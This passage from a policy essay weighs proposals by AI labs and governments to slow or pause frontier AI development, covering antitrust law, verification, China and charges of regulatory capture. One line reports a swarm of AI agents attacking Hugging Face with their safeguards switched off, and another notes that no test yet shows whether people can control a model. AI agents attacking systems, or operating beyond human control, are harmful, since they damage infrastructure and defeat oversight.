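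However, they propose a remedy for a race. Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on common standards so that the careful ones do not lose out, and they complain that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals do anything comparable. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says the plan differs from Amodei's mainly in who decides, since OpenAI relies on an agreement among labs and Anthropic relies on the law. Altman and Brockman do not say where the lowest limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. An agreement with those gaps could work in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma a lab would break it.

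OpenAI proposes to set the thresholds by combining perplexity with other evaluations. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which labs can predict well. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. If ten times as much computing power lowers the loss from 2 to 1.78, perplexity falls from 7.4 to 5.9. Labs can measure perplexity early and precisely, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can break into a network. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and does not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, Diario TI reports. OpenAI's figures also come from its internal code, so nobody else can verify them.

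None of these proposals is a pause in FLI's sense. Amodei considers a pause undesirable partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, which leaves open what he would think of a pause that included them. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it covered all the relevant parties. This question is a good way to distinguish the readings, because someone who objects only to stopping while others continue would say yes. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would say no, because Amodei also believes that labs can build AI safely and that its benefits are too great to delay.

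### Antitrust law, verification and China

Antitrust law exists to prevent agreements like one among competitors to develop their products more slowly. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, courts could treat a pacing agreement as restricting output or slowing innovation. Existing protections for joint research only partly cover such an agreement. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) had raised the same problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

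Whether a coordinated pause would be legal under antitrust law depends largely on which test a court applies. Some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal even if they do some good. Courts judge others by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Lawfare describes several remedies. Congress could create a safe harbour for cooperation on safety, perhaps modelled on the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Even without a new law, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

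OpenAI asked lawmakers whether a coordinated pause would break the law, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026), which cites Wired. But Altman argued on 14 September that labs did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He mentioned independent auditors and "safety cases", in which OpenAI argues before a major training run that the run will be safe. A lab can do these things alone without legal risk. The race reading, however, requires labs to agree to slow down together, and for that they would need an exemption or a government order. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies doubt that the largest labs should get an exemption, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

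Antitrust law matters much less on the system reading. A lab that thinks its next model is too dangerous to build can legally stop without consulting its competitors. Governments can also order every lab to stop, and companies that obey the same law are not conspiring with each other.

Verification is difficult on every reading. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next training run or will see the day it starts, so nobody else can confirm the six-week delay. The author also doubts the 14-day wait, because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety work and is therefore exempt. He does believe that something was delayed, because Anthropic mentioned the delay in its share-offering prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

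The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem to arms control. The test-ban treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. Amodei models an international speed limit on SALT, the American–Soviet talks that capped missiles, which satellites can count. But a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

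This is a strong argument against relying on satellites, but embedded evaluators would be inside the building. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. They could see whether a training run had begun, which is most of what a rival needs to know on the race reading, and a long lead would be harder to build in secret. On the system reading, they would also have to judge whether people could control the model, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Access has been a problem too. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee can see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

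A speed limit that bound only American labs would bring back the catch-up objection. Amodei wants to slow American labs while keeping China behind through controls on chip exports, stronger protection against theft, and measures against the unauthorized copying of models. He also proposes four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The state-run Global Times rejected his plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Trump also rejected a slowdown.

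Export controls may address the wrong thing, according to a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. As The New Indian Express explains it, two players race, and the outcome depends on the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how costly loss of control would be, and how sure they are that the prize exists. There are four outcomes: both pause, both race, both would like to pause but each fears that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses and the follower sprints. The modellers call the last one Subversion. It ends when the follower grows more afraid of a catastrophe, and reducing the follower's supply of chips does not end it.

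If the model is right, giving China evidence about incidents could do more for a pause than withholding hardware. The White House has taken a step in this direction by agreeing with China on a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomes. China also might not sprint, since Rendall and colleagues found that it did not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence. Sharing evidence and controlling chips are compatible up to a point. Chip controls preserve the American lead and so make a pause less risky for American labs, but they also make it harder to persuade China that the pause is about safety.

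The nearest thing to a coordinated agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, and Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). Outside auditors could make it easier for labs to trust one another. But a lab that gains by being careless faces no penalty under the accord, so it does little to resolve a prisoner's dilemma.

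### Who benefits and who decides

Many critics think the labs want rules to protect themselves from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the Trump administration's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could meet the requirements Amodei proposes, and that the requirements would crush newcomers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls his plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic's embedded evaluators become a competitive advantage once the state forces other labs to accept them too.

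The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because a ban brought them customers. Il Foglio applies this idea to Amodei, saying he is both the preacher and the bootlegger. This is a fair description of his position, but it doesn't show that he is wrong, just as the bootleggers' profits weren't evidence about whether alcohol was harmful.

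Il Foglio's complaint about evidence is more useful. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The newspaper says that he does not explain how he arrived at this forecast, and that the agents in the real attack were running with their production safeguards deliberately switched off. A badly wrong forecast may lead labs and governments to accept a slowdown they do not yet need. But if the forecast is roughly right, it is only a minor objection to the rules that Anthropic would profit from them.

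Amodei's proposed law partly answers the charge of regulatory capture. According to Diario TI, it would apply only to frontier companies, let American states pass stricter rules, and leave companies liable for the harm they cause. A company that wanted only protection would be unlikely to propose these terms. However, a small company that succeeds will eventually become a frontier company, and will then face the full cost of compliance just as it begins to threaten the leaders.

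The race reading has a deeper difficulty with capture. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader is safer the further ahead it is, so rules that protect the leading labs from newcomers would reduce the danger, even though critics call the result a cartel. People who accept this have to decide how much private power to tolerate in exchange for safety that isn't guaranteed, because even a lone firm may go too far if its profits keep growing with every improvement. The trade-off hardly arises on the system reading, since a prohibition that binds every lab leaves nobody with a superintelligence to profit from.

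Some of the industry's leaders acknowledge the problem. Infobae reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported slowing down provided that a handful of organizations could not control the mechanism, and that he wanted broad representation of countries, fields and universities. Altman said one of two ways AI could go very wrong was for one lab to have too much power. Amodei said he would accept some form of joint governance by democratic governments. But the law he proposes would let a qualified agency set the thresholds, and OpenAI would leave them to an agreement among labs. Of the proposals since 2023 that have drawn wide support, only FLI's Statement on Superintelligence makes the public's consent a condition for going ahead, and FLI has not said how to measure that consent.
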